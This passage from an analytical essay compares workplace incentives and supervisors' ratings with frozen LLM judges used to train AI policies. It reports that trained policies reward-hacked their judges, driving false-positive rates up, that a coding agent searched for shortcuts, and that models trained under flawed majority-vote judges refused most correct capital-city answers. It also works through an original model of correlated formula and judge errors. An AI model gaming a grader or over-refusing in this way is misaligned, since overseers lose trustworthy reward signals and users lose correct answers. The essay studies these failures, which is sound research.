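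Bribery has no clear counterpart either. The supervisor in Tirole's model hides proof in return for favors, but a frozen judge scores each answer with no memory of earlier ones and cannot benefit from a favor. Something like bribery might arise if judges kept learning or depended on the policy's assessment of them, much as the online retailer's employees gave higher ratings when they rated each other.

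### Speed, motives and a fixed target

A worker at Lincoln Electric gets two ratings a year, while the policies that Wang trained received 64 scores at every step. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, the judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting level to 100 percent after about 26 steps, or 1,650 answers. Only one of four runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached that halfway point.

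These judges stayed the same throughout training, while people adjust. The payers in Robin and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to agreement that workers could have faked. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep improving the grader. A supervisor's judgment improves somewhat without anyone planning it, as she hears complaints and catches people trying to fool her.

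Workers get few trials, but they can partly make up for this by asking colleagues what the boss likes and by planning tricks they have never tried. They also have reasons to hold back, such as pride in their work or fear of losing their job. A policy needs no motive, but training can reinforce a trick only after the policy happens to produce it, which is why none of the flaws under study spread in the unseeded runs of Lyu and colleagues. This contrast is weaker for an agent that can search for shortcuts within a single task, as the coding agent did.

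### When formula and judge are both distorted

Baker and colleagues extended their model to a firm whose judgment is also distorted, independently of the distortion in the formula. The calculation below is an original illustration based on this version, but it allows the two distortions to be correlated and leaves out the risk of reneging.

The formula rewards effort at a rate μ that changes from day to day, and the judge does so at a rate ε. Both average 1, and their variances are v and u. If the total incentive is T and the judge decides a share s of it, the worker responds to the mixture

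m = (1 − s)μ + sε.

She chooses effort Tm/2γ, where γ sets how fast the cost of effort rises. The mixture also averages 1. If ρ is the correlation between μ and ε, its variance is

V = (1 − s)²v + s²u + 2s(1 − s)ρ√(vu).

The gross gain, before subtracting the worker's outside wage, is her average effort minus its cost:

gross gain = [2T − (1 + V)T²] / 4γ.

It peaks at T = 1/(1 + V), where it equals 1/[4γ(1 + V)], and returns to zero at twice that incentive.

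Suppose the formula and the judge each have a variance of 2 and each determine half of the incentive, so that V is 1 + ρ. If their errors are independent, V falls to 1, the best total incentive rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the gross gain rises by half, from 1/12γ to 1/8γ. If their errors are identical, V is still 2 and the judge adds nothing.

| Measures used | V | Best total incentive | Gross gain (formula alone = 1) | Incentive at which the gain is gone |
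|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Formula and judge, identical errors | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Formula and judge, correlation 0.39 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| Formula and judge, independent errors | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Formula and judge, errors that cancel | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Judgment removes the decline that gaming causes only if V is zero. That requires either a judge with no distortion who decides the whole incentive, or a judge whose errors exactly offset the formula's. One example of offsetting errors involves the mechanic whose μ is 0 on two warranty days and 3 on the sales day. If her supervisor notices only warranty work, ε might be 1.5 on the warranty days and 0 on the sales day. With a third of the incentive on the formula and two-thirds on the supervisor's judgment, m is 1 every day, because the formula rewards the sales work that the supervisor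 misses. The curve still falls once T exceeds 1, but only because the firm then pays more for a success than it is worth.

Judgment moves the peak if it reduces V without bringing it to zero. This is possible whenever

ρ < √(v/u).

A judge less distorted than the formula always meets this condition, and so does any judge whose errors are independent of the formula's. If the judge's errors have a variance of 8 and the formula's have a variance of 2, the correlation between them has to be below 0.5. Otherwise the best weight to put on judgment is zero.

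Suppose an employer mistakes shared errors for independent ones and sets the total incentive at 1/2. With identical errors, γ = 3 and an outside wage of 0.02, its profit is 0.0008, about a tenth of what it could earn using the formula alone.

The same problem limits panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

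k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

which gives 2.2 for this panel. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. By the same measure, Kohli found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes among human annotators, so a committee of supervisors may gain more from its size.

In the illustration, nine independent judges with a variance of 2 each would reduce V to 0.22 and support a total incentive of 0.82. If their distortions had a correlation of 0.39, V would be 0.92 and the best incentive 0.52, barely higher than with two independent measures. During training, a model may learn the errors that its judges share. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former states, and the two models then refused 85 and 95 percent of the other capitals.

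So far the judge's distortion has stayed the same however much depended on the judge's opinion, but influence can make it grow. Suppose the errors are independent, the formula's variance is still 2, and the judge's is 2 + 72B², where B is the judged bonus. The number 72 is arbitrary, and makes the judge's variance 4 when B is 1/6 and 6.5 when B is 1/4. If the employer keeps the two bonuses equal, the best total incentive is 1/3, no higher than with the formula alone, and the gross gain is only a sixth larger. At a total of 1/2, which was best when influence had no effect, the gain is about a third smaller than the most the formula alone could produce. The employer does better with a formula bonus of 0.29 and a judged bonus of 0.13, which together produce a gain about a third larger than the formula alone.

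Brown found that women's raises fell behind only where ratings set pay, which suggests that a supervisor's distortion can grow with the stakes even without influence. A frozen judge does not change, but its errors matter more as training shifts the policy's answers toward them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this happened under the weak judge but not the strong one, so a constant variance may describe a strong judge reasonably well.
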